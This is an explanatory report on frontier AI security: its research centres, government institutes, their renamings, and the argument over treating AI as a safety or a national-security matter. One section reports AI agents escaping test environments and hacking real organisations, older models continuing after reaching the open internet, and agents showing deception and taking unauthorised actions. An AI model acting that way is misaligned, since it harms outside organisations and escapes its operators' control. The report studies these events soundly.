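# Frontier AI Security: What Its Research Centres Study and How They Relate to National Security

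## What frontier AI security covers and who works on it

Frontier AI security is a field of research and policy that covers attacks people carry out with the most capable AI models, attacks on the models themselves, and the models' effects on relations between rival states. Its researchers work in government institutes, intelligence agencies, think tanks, company associations and non-profits, mostly in the United States and Britain. Apart from the intelligence agencies, most of these bodies took their present form only in the last few years.

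### Four basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The newest model behind ChatGPT or Claude is an example, since it can help with both a tax form and a broken spreadsheet. A bank's fraud filter is not frontier AI, however good it is, because it does only one job. A model is no longer at the frontier once better ones arrive, but it can still help with any harm it could help with before.

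Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer that holds the only copy can charge for access and refuse users, but a thief with a copy can use the model without the developer's permission. Running a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are expensive, so some thieves could do little with stolen weights, though a state could do a great deal.

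Many leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, so the developers can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can later withdraw access, because deleting the original files doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Like a driving test, it gives useful but incomplete evidence of what will happen later, in ordinary use. To test hacking ability, evaluators often use a "cyber range", which is a mock computer network, and record how far into it the model gets without help.

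### The three questions

The field's first question is what attackers can do with a model. It became pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had by itself found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. *Introducing The Attack Surface*, the opening post of a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites that report as one reason for starting the newsletter. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking skill. A version of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved a complex cyber range developed by British government evaluators.

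Once a model completes a test in full, the test cannot measure further progress, which is one reason to use an open-ended measure instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish alone. That length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow, so the trend is stronger evidence that models are improving than of how they would perform against a company's defences.

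AI misuse can extend beyond computers. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, the risk teams at the British and American state institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The paper examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. The word "credible" is deliberately weak, leaving open how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with the best other means available, which the field calls uplift.

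Frontier AI security researchers study how someone could steal or sabotage a model. In *After Mythos*, a set of proposals to the White House, the think tank IAPS judged that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal attackers. Model weights are the obvious target, but IAPS also listed algorithmic insights, training data and physical infrastructure. A rival who obtained these could reproduce American capabilities, shorten its own research, or look for weaknesses in systems already in use. A saboteur might corrupt a training run or damage a data centre to make a model fail. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

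The third question is how AI changes relations between armed rivals. Much of the peace between nuclear powers rests on deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects unbearable retaliation. Researchers ask whether AI could weaken that expectation, or give a state that is falling behind a reason to strike its rival's AI projects first. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. It sorts the possible effects into three groups: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit, worked with the Future of Life Institute to survey national security practitioners. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National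 Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) reports on the meeting IST then held about the results. Interviews and surveys show what decision-makers believe, which matters a good deal in deterrence. They cannot settle whether those beliefs are right, and researchers cannot test them in a realistic simulation of a nuclear crisis, as they can test cyberattacks on a simulated network.

The questions overlap. An attack on a data centre raises questions of protection for the company that owns it and of stability for the governments that must decide whether to order such an attack or how to respond to one.

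### Two neighbouring fields

Ordinary cybersecurity protects computers, networks and data against intruders, whatever tools the intruders use. A hospital technician who repairs a flaw in the mail server is doing cybersecurity, while a researcher who measures whether a model could have found that flaw unaided is doing frontier AI security, as is an engineer who protects the model's weights. The two fields overlap when models find flaws faster than people repair them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls for a joint effort across sectors to repair the key flaws that frontier models have revealed, followed by AI-enabled defences that watch for new ones. It also recommends that every business that uses software harden its defences, ideally within a few months. Nearly all of this work is conventional cybersecurity,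 although frontier models have prompted it. Biological misuse of models, however, has no counterpart in cybersecurity.

Military use of AI is also a separate area, because the users are a state's own forces. IAPS cites Palantir's Maven Smart System, which, combined with frontier models, has generated and ranked targets across thousands of American strikes in Iran. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release and set up a board that can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring that are not required by statute. The main issues are whether the system works, who is responsible for its errors and how quickly units can get it. These become frontier AI security issues when an enemy might tamper with the model, or when a rival state sees the deployment as a threat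 and reacts.

The White House roughly followed this division in 2026. It issued an executive order on AI innovation and security and a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in the national security agencies, as Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains. Several of the organisations, however, study both.

### Who does the work

State evaluators test models on a government's behalf. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, says its mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding of advanced AI". It has priority access to leading models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

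Security agencies know more about what hostile states are attempting but can publish less of it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warns British organisations about foreign spies. In a rare public disclosure on 2 December 2026, the US government announced through the NSA that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

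Outside government, the non-profit METR evaluates models and compares the policies under which developers test their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published policies of twelve companies. Commercial firms such as Scale AI also run evaluations. Other organisations act as go-betweens, passing technical findings from AI companies to government and telling the companies what government needs. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced one of these, the Frontier Security Institute.

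| Kind | Examples and their hosts | Task | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| State evaluators | AISI (British government); CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Test frontier models and improve the tests | Ministers, officials, developers |
| Security agencies | NSA (US Defense Department); MI5 (British government) | Track hostile states and warn likely targets | Governments, firms at risk |
| Think-tank centres | Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND); Frontier Security team (IAPS) | Study threats and propose policy | Policymakers, developers |
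| Industry bodies | Frontier Model Forum (member companies) | Pool developers' knowledge of severe risks | Developers, legislators |
| Private and non-profit evaluators | Scale AI (a company); METR (independent) | Test models, compare company policies | Developers, governments, the public |
| Go-between organisations | Frontier Security Institute (Center for AI Safety) | Carry findings to government and needs back | Defence and intelligence officials, Congress, developers |

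The think-tank centres study more than the three questions. RAND, a large American research institute, lists eight research areas for its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), the successor to two earlier RAND centres. Its AI Security area covers both the protection of frontier systems and the assessment of what models can do in cyberattacks, which are the subjects of the first two questions. It also partly addresses the third through its interest in strategic consequences. A second area, AIxBio, covers misuse at the intersection of AI and biotechnology, and includes Canary, a joint initiative with METR on risk evaluation and biosecurity. The Compute area covers the processing power that frontier AI needs and how governments could use it as leverage. There are also areas for energy and for legal and policy options.

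Two of the eight areas hardly depend on AI. Bioresilience covers detecting and containing outbreaks, and Mirror Biology covers a possible form of life, built from mirror-image molecules, that might endanger people, animals and plants. Both make sense as hedges. For example, if misuse of a model led to an epidemic, early detection would help however the attacker had learned to cause it. The last area, AI Analysts, is a project to have AI do the centre's own research faster and at a larger scale.

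The Frontier Security team at IAPS works closer to the core of the field. It has written about AI agents that can hack autonomously and how to give defenders access to such models before attackers. But it has also published on military decision-making and the risks of AI systems that developers use internally before release.

### The Frontier Security Institute

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, announced the institute on 2 June 2026. CAIS described it as a "translation layer" between frontier AI developers and what it calls the National Security Enterprise, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. The institute's premise is that developers and the people who must buy, govern and use their models for defence do not understand one another well enough.

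Its leaders come almost entirely from the government side of that gap. Isaac "Ike" Harris, the executive director, was a US Navy surface warfare officer for 23 years and commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. He later worked on China and technology security at the Pentagon, on the staff of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and at Exiger, a supply-chain risk company. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce. Aaron Frank, the director of research, is a computational social scientist who used to work at RAND. Susan Malandrino, who runs communications, advised the president of the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. FAS's *Isaac A. Harris*, a biography of Harris, still has the heading "CAIS Federal", which is probably an earlier name for the same venture.

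CAIS gave the institute three initial subjects: securing advanced models, the effect of AI on geopolitical stability, and how national security operators test and use AI systems. The first two are the field's second and third questions, while the last belongs mostly to military use. The list does not include the field's first question, attackers' use of models. *Isaac A. Harris*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), where Harris is an adjunct fellow, places more emphasis on military use, describing the institute's focus as policy for deploying AI to American national security operators.

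Harris discussed the difficulty of testing models for operators on a podcast from ChinaTalk, a publication on technology and China, whose hosts asked how anyone evaluates a model for a war that a country can fight only once. Developers can run a software-engineering test many times and count successes, but a negotiation with Iran happens once and cannot be reset, so a score from repeated trials is a poor guide.

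A draft of the institute's website from May 2026 contains a somewhat different plan. In Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, the draft home page, the institute called itself a "clearinghouse" that would gather findings from companies which, it argued, cannot legally exchange them directly. It set out four lines of work:

- "Lab Distillation", a digest of findings from several AI companies with the names removed, unrelated to distillation in the technical sense;
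- a framework, developed with Scale AI, for testing models against particular national security uses;
- research on how AI affects the balance between nuclear powers;
- a week-long course for federal policymakers, in partnership with George Mason University.

The first of these could provide evidence about attackers, since companies see attempts at misuse that outsiders do not. The draft has no separate line for protecting models from theft, although this came first in the June announcement. Either the plan changed within weeks or the draft was incomplete. The institute also described its deterrence research as the first sustained programme on AI and deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with IST's own centre on technology and strategic stability and its work on AI in nuclear command systems.

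The draft of the Frontier Security Institute's *Research* lists all publications as forthcoming. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Newsroom* shows nothing from the institute after the founding notice, but it also omits a later announcement, so it is not a reliable record of the institute's output. In that announcement, the institute named its first 14 fellows, who will advise on assessments, wargames and briefings. It listed protection from "theft and sabotage" first among its aims, followed by helping government field AI with confidence and strengthening government's position against adversaries. Two of the fellows have worked on counterterrorism, and two others are former CIA analysts, one of whom led the agency's analysis of Chinese technology. Several have worked for or with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. None of the 14 short biographies mentions a job at a frontier AI company,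 so the institute will have to rely on CAIS or the companies themselves for that experience.

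## How the organisations came about

The oldest organisations in the field grew out of defence studies and began work in 2019, well before ChatGPT. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems under human control and prevent large-scale accidents, began moving into government in large numbers only in 2023. Since then, the British and American governments have renamed and moved their AI organisations more often than they have founded new ones.

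### A commission and a university centre

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in the annual law that authorises defence spending. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the commission, according to the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021). The law gave the 15 commissioners a list of subjects that began with national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, with workforce, ethics and the risks of military use further down.

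The commissioners started work in spring 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, they published recommendations as they went, because AI was changing too fast to wait until the end, and they attached draft laws and executive orders. Congress put some of these into its defence act for 2021 before the final report came out in March 2021. Although the commission was temporary, it left behind a habit of measuring the United States against its rivals and a direct route into legislation, both drawn from defence policy.

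Georgetown University launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on 28 February 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* named Jason Matheny as the founding director. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and was also a commissioner on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). CSET's first staff included a senior CIA analyst, a Pentagon director of cyber policy, and people from DeepMind and OpenAI.

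In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he divided the centre's work into three streams:

- comparing countries' AI capabilities through their investment, publications, data and hardware;
- trade and workforce policy, including how to protect information from theft and misuse;
- the effect of AI on other strategic technologies, and how competing nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

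Theft and miscalculation are still central to the field. No separate stream of work covered the use of AI models by criminals or terrorists. In 2019 Matheny called the AI systems of the time "pretty primitive" and worried most about how easily they broke, which is almost the opposite of the main worry today.

### RAND and the British taskforce

Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to lead policy on technology and national security. RAND named him its president from 5 July 2022 (RAND, 2022). Under him, RAND opened a Global and Emerging Risks division with two initial centres. The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) studied how AI and biotechnology change competition and threats between states, while the Meselson Center worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. Their work overlapped. RAND's job notice, *AI / Bio Senior Research Project Manager for the Meselson Center*,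 gives frontier AI security as one of the Meselson Center's two purposes and lists a report on securing model weights beside one on mirror life.

In April 2023, the British government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to help the country adopt safe AI. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) When Ian Hogarth started as chair in June, the science department employed one researcher in frontier AI. On 7 September, ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

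The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that it had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations known for AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its partners included RAND and ARC Evals, which later became METR. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a deputy national security adviser. Intelligence officials were therefore advising the project 17 months before "security" appeared in its successor's name.

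The Prime Minister announced the Frontier AI Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October 2023. Donelan told a House of Lords committee on 2 November that the government would publish the institute's functions that day, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff. The science department kept the Taskforce's two other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

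The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support duties set out in an executive order that President Biden had just signed.

### What the renamings changed

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its original mandate. The new mandate is in a government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and in a letter Kyle sent ten days later to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

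| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Test whether models help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or acquiring weapons | Study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks | Kept |
| Other crime | No separate work | Fraud and child sexual abuse images; new criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts", one of four test areas | A matter for other programmes in the science department | Dropped |
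| Other social effects | Psychological harm, privacy, effects on democracy | No mention | Unclear |
| Safeguards | Attack them to find their limits | No mention | Kept in practice |
| Loss of human control | One of four test areas | Missing from the press release, present in Kyle's letter | Kept |
| Range of models | The most advanced, including open-source ones | Open or closed, from any country | Kept, with new stress on foreign models |
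| Security partners | The "defence and national security community" | The defence ministry's laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and others by name | Expanded |

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is accurate for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but not for bias, which the 2023 plan clearly included. He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the founding paper had never assigned to the institute, although it did mention disinformation. Some research on social effects continued. The institute's website features a large study of how conversational AI persuades people, and still lists safeguards among its subjects.

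Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mandate, which changed more than the British institute's did.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
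| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards | Kept, without the word "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
| Evaluations | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Foreign systems | No mention | Adversaries' capabilities, backdoors and covert influence; worldwide adoption of foreign AI | Added |
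| Domestic partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Industry, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments | Shifted towards security |
| Other countries | Align work with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of standards | Replaced |
| Host | NIST | NIST | Kept |

The 2025 list omits loss of control, but so did the founding announcement, so this is weak evidence that the topic was cut. There is clearer evidence of a change in outlook. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's summary, the institute's May 2024 strategy started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, yet the mandate he issued contains far more national security work than the one it replaced.

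CAISI began with a small budget and no law establishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's and noted bills in both chambers of Congress to establish it in statute. A later draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Department set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment, using the word "Security" as the British institute's new name does.

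### Mergers and new bodies since 2025

RAND merged TASP and the Meselson Center into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) on 1 October 2025, ending the overlap between two centres that had both worked on AI and biotechnology. Some of RAND's AI work remained outside CAST. *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), RAND's March announcement of a new head for CAST's parent division, lists a separate centre on the geopolitics of AI.

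The next additions came from two non-profits in 2026. IAPS's Frontier Security team started its newsletter, and on 2 June the Center for AI Safety announced the Frontier Security Institute.

The British Prime Minister broke up the science department on 22 July 2026. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. It also announced a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, to focus mainly on growth, prosperity and better public services. Ministers had separated similar work from safety testing in 2023, but one department is now responsible for both again.

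Some of the same people are also involved. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, would run the new one. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, would also advise the AI Taskforce on security.

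### Four explanations for the growth

**Rising capabilities** best explain the organisations founded in 2023. In her foreword to the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", and her government had announced its first taskforce about five months after that release. Rising capabilities also help explain the IAPS newsletter, which Anthropic's Mythos report of April 2026 helped to prompt. It is unclear whether they explain the Frontier Security Institute, which had a draft website in May and a full set of leaders at its June launch, so its planning probably began before that report.

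AI capabilities explain much less about 2018 and 2019. When Matheny founded CSET, he was describing AI systems as fragile and primitive. Officials' interest in AI had risen, by his account over the previous four years, and think tanks had not kept up with it. Expectations of AI could have produced that interest even if no dangerous model existed. Capabilities also explain little about the renamings. Officials in Washington could see the same "clear upward trend" that Kyle's letter cited, over 18 months, in abilities relevant to national security, but they wrote a very different mandate.

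**Philanthropic money** explains the founding of CSET more directly than that of any other body. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the funder's support in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on the day the centre opened. Donations also help explain CAST, because RAND says that donors support much of CAST's research and that the centre initiates much of that research itself. A think tank with such funds can study a danger before any government department asks it to. But philanthropy does not account for NSCAI, the British taskforces or either safety institute, which legislators and ministers created. The grant to CSET explains how a new centre could open as the largest of its kind in the country, but not why a donor wanted one in 2019.

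**Movement of staff** better explains why the organisations resemble one another. Matheny went from intelligence research to CSET, the White House and RAND, and CSET and RAND both combined technical specialists with people from national security. RAND's job notice *Biosecurity Research Resident* lists people who used to work at the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI. People who change jobs this way take their contacts and research questions with them, which may be why RAND was among the British Taskforce's first partners.

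The movement of people is less convincing as a cause of the organisations' founding. The Taskforce hired its safety researchers after ministers had created it, and Ilott was appointed to the new AI Taskforce after the decision to set it up. RAND is harder to judge. Its trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates, according to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant*. They may have chosen him because they already wanted more work on emerging technology, which would make his arrival partly a result of RAND's change of direction.

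**Changes of government** explain the American renaming well. Lutnick acted under President Trump's direction, less than five months after the inauguration, and presented the change as a break with the previous administration's approach. They explain the British renaming less well. Labour had taken office seven months before Kyle's speech, but he insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed, stayed on as chair. The speech also came less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, which may have influenced the choice of words, although Kyle gave other reasons.

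The general reorganisation that transferred AISI in July 2026 also moved responsibility for fraud, digital identity and local growth, so the transfer needs no explanation specific to AI. The new AI Taskforce does need one, because ministers could have moved the institute without creating a taskforce. None of the organisations founded from 2018 to 2023 resulted from a change of the party in power. Congress created NSCAI in the second year of Trump's first term, the Commerce Department set up its institute in Biden's third year, and the Conservatives had led the British government for 13 years when they announced the first taskforce.

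## Security and safety: what the change of word changes

In ordinary use, security is about harm that an adversary causes, and safety is about harm that happens without one. A factory locks its gate for security and fits a blade guard to its saw for safety. Governments care about the difference because it suggests who should do the work. Police, soldiers and spies deal with adversaries, while inspectors and engineers deal with accidents.

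Engineers define safety by the hazard, regardless of its cause. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, usually to protect lives, the environment or military assets. On that definition, a leaking reactor is unsafe whether a valve failed or a saboteur opened it.

AI researchers came to use "safety" in yet another way, to cover both models that act against their designers' intentions and models that help people build weapons. When British ministers renamed their institute, they therefore replaced a word that already included most of what "security" covers.

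### Four cases

A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is an adversary, which makes this a security problem. Yet much of the remedy is what developers call safety work, such as training the model to refuse. Khlaaf and West deny that misuse is a safety hazard in the traditional sense, because the model is giving useful answers as its designers intended. They compare it to criminals' use of ordinary software. The comparison describes the attacker fairly but leaves out the developer, who can prevent some of the harm by changing the product, much as a manufacturer can.

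Stolen weights fit the usual distinction best, because a thief takes something its owner was trying to protect. Even so, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests a standard definition of a "critical AI safety incident" that includes the theft of weights alongside failed biological safeguards and loss of control. Grouping them is practical because companies would have about 72 hours to report an incident, and by then they may not know whether a thief, a careless employee or the model itself was responsible.

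Suppose next that a welfare department uses a model to choose which claims to check for fraud, and the model flags one ethnic group far more often than the evidence warrants. Families lose payments, although nobody has attacked the system. The usual distinction correctly classes this as a safety problem, which a security institute has no obvious reason to study, however many families it affects. The classification does not indicate how much the problem matters.

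The incidents of July 2026 are the hardest to classify as security or safety. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the three had noticed.

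An outside firm, Irregular, ran the Anthropic tests, which were hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

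This was a break-in for Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to contain its own product. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reports that Hugging Face's staff detected the intruder on 16 July and could tell that it was an autonomous system, but did not know whose. Although Hugging Face was the victim, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a lesson about "AI safety", and OpenAI spoke of "model security and safety".

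No person had chosen to attack these organisations, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had not failed at their task either, which is the usual kind of malfunction. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. The agent worked competently on the wrong target, which does not fit the usual distinction between security and safety. One contractor's mistake cannot explain all such cases. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British evaluation had also found agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models taking unauthorised actions online.

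### Why loss of control counts as security

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop or correct it. AI safety researchers studied it first, and security specialists now consider it part of their field too, partly because the defences are the same. Companies have long guarded against insiders, employees who misuse their legitimate access, by limiting what each person may do and recording what they do. An AI agent with access to a company's systems needs similar limits and records.

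For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field should work on. The group ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance, and the study of "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure it runs on, fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of testing and auditing the paper recommends. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the paper. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the auditing recommendations, but it gives less reason to doubt that agents can act as intruders, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also reported.

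The possible consequences are another reason. Kyle told the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves", and connected this to the use of AI in infrastructure that keeps the country secure. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists reliable and controllable AI behaviour among American national security interests. *Technical AI Governance*, a page of publications from Apollo Research, which evaluates models for loss of control, presents the problem as a threat to "national security and humanity".

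Politics probably plays a part as well. In his March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht suggested that safety advocates were looking for a message that would suit the Trump administration. He thought Republicans had little interest in regulating a commercial technology but more interest in making a strategic one reliable.

Treating the model as an intruder can distract investigators from the cause of an incident. Anthropic's three break-ins followed from a misunderstanding between two companies about an internet connection, the kind of cause accident investigators look for. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly argues that AI risk arises from interactions between capable tools and the institutions that use them. A laboratory can reasonably assume the model is hostile when designing a test environment but still assume ordinary human error when investigating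 why it failed.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), goes further in joining the two approaches. Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's theory that complex technologies produce accidents in normal operation. A country that copes well with recurring AI accidents could then overtake one that develops the best systems first, because it would keep more of AI's benefits. If he is right, preventing accidents would make a country stronger. His scenarios illustrate this possibility but cannot show how likely it is.

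### The argument for a national security approach

The argument for treating frontier AI as a national security matter has three premises: the possible harm is national in scale, states have powers and information about threats that companies lack, and officials act sooner on security claims than on other claims.

**Scale.** A successful attack on a power grid, or the release of an engineered pathogen, could affect a whole country. Khlaaf and West consider claims that AI could cause harm on this scale speculative. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, on the grounds that AI is a tool for supporting or automating decisions and not itself a weapon. A harder objection to answer is that scale alone does not make something a security matter, since a biased benefits system can also do harm nationwide. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*,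 point out that governments routinely require safety reports from drug makers and the aviation industry without invoking national security.

Defenders can reply that a hostile state, unlike a drug's side effects, adapts to the defences it meets. The July incidents also make the hacking risk less speculative than it was when Khlaaf and West wrote, but they were break-ins at individual organisations and fell far short of national harm. The premise is well enough supported to justify preparation, and best supported for hacking.

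Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face state threats that no single company can counter. A government can share classified warnings, vet staff, pay for defences that have no commercial return and threaten a foreign state with consequences. The specialists they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first.

The objection is that governments, and intelligence agencies in particular, may not understand the technology. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that independent evaluation organisations have the most expertise outside the developers. He adds that people worried about safety were glad that two of these organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and would have felt much worse if an intelligence agency had done it.

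Governments can hire technical experts, though. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the British AI minister says the AI Security Institute has over a hundred. That is a good reply to the charge that governments lack technical knowledge. But the institute is a civilian body, so its success supports building technical expertise within the state, not handing the subject to the security agencies.

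**Speed.** Leicht gives an American example of security concerns moving officials to act quickly. Small banks' worries about cybersecurity got the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, involved, and when the investor David Sacks fought the resulting executive order, he won only a short delay and a shorter period for reviewing models. But exaggerated claims would persuade officials just as well, so a habit of acting fast on security claims rewards people who overstate them.

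The events of June 2026 show the danger. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US commerce secretary sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the order partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply otherwise. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

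A defender could answer that officials corrected the mistake within 18 days, and that waiting to act on a real flaw might have done more harm. Leicht doubts that the correction was complete. He thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first, although no law requires it.

The premises support some emergency powers, technical staff in government and early warnings for companies. They do not show that officials should use letters or secret criteria to decide who may use a model, the practice that most worries critics of the national security approach.

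### Does the record fit securitisation?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In securitisation, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts the claim, that person gains permission to set ordinary rules aside. The term describes how a claim about danger changes what a government may do, and does not imply that the threat is false.

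Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They separated the language of threat, which names an enemy and calls for exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which describes less definite dangers and calls for precaution. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentioned China 696 times, 10.67 per cent of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34 per cent regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.60 per cent concerned militarisation and 20.32 per cent regulation. This contrast may reflect the different purposes of a defence commission's report and a White House order more than any trend.

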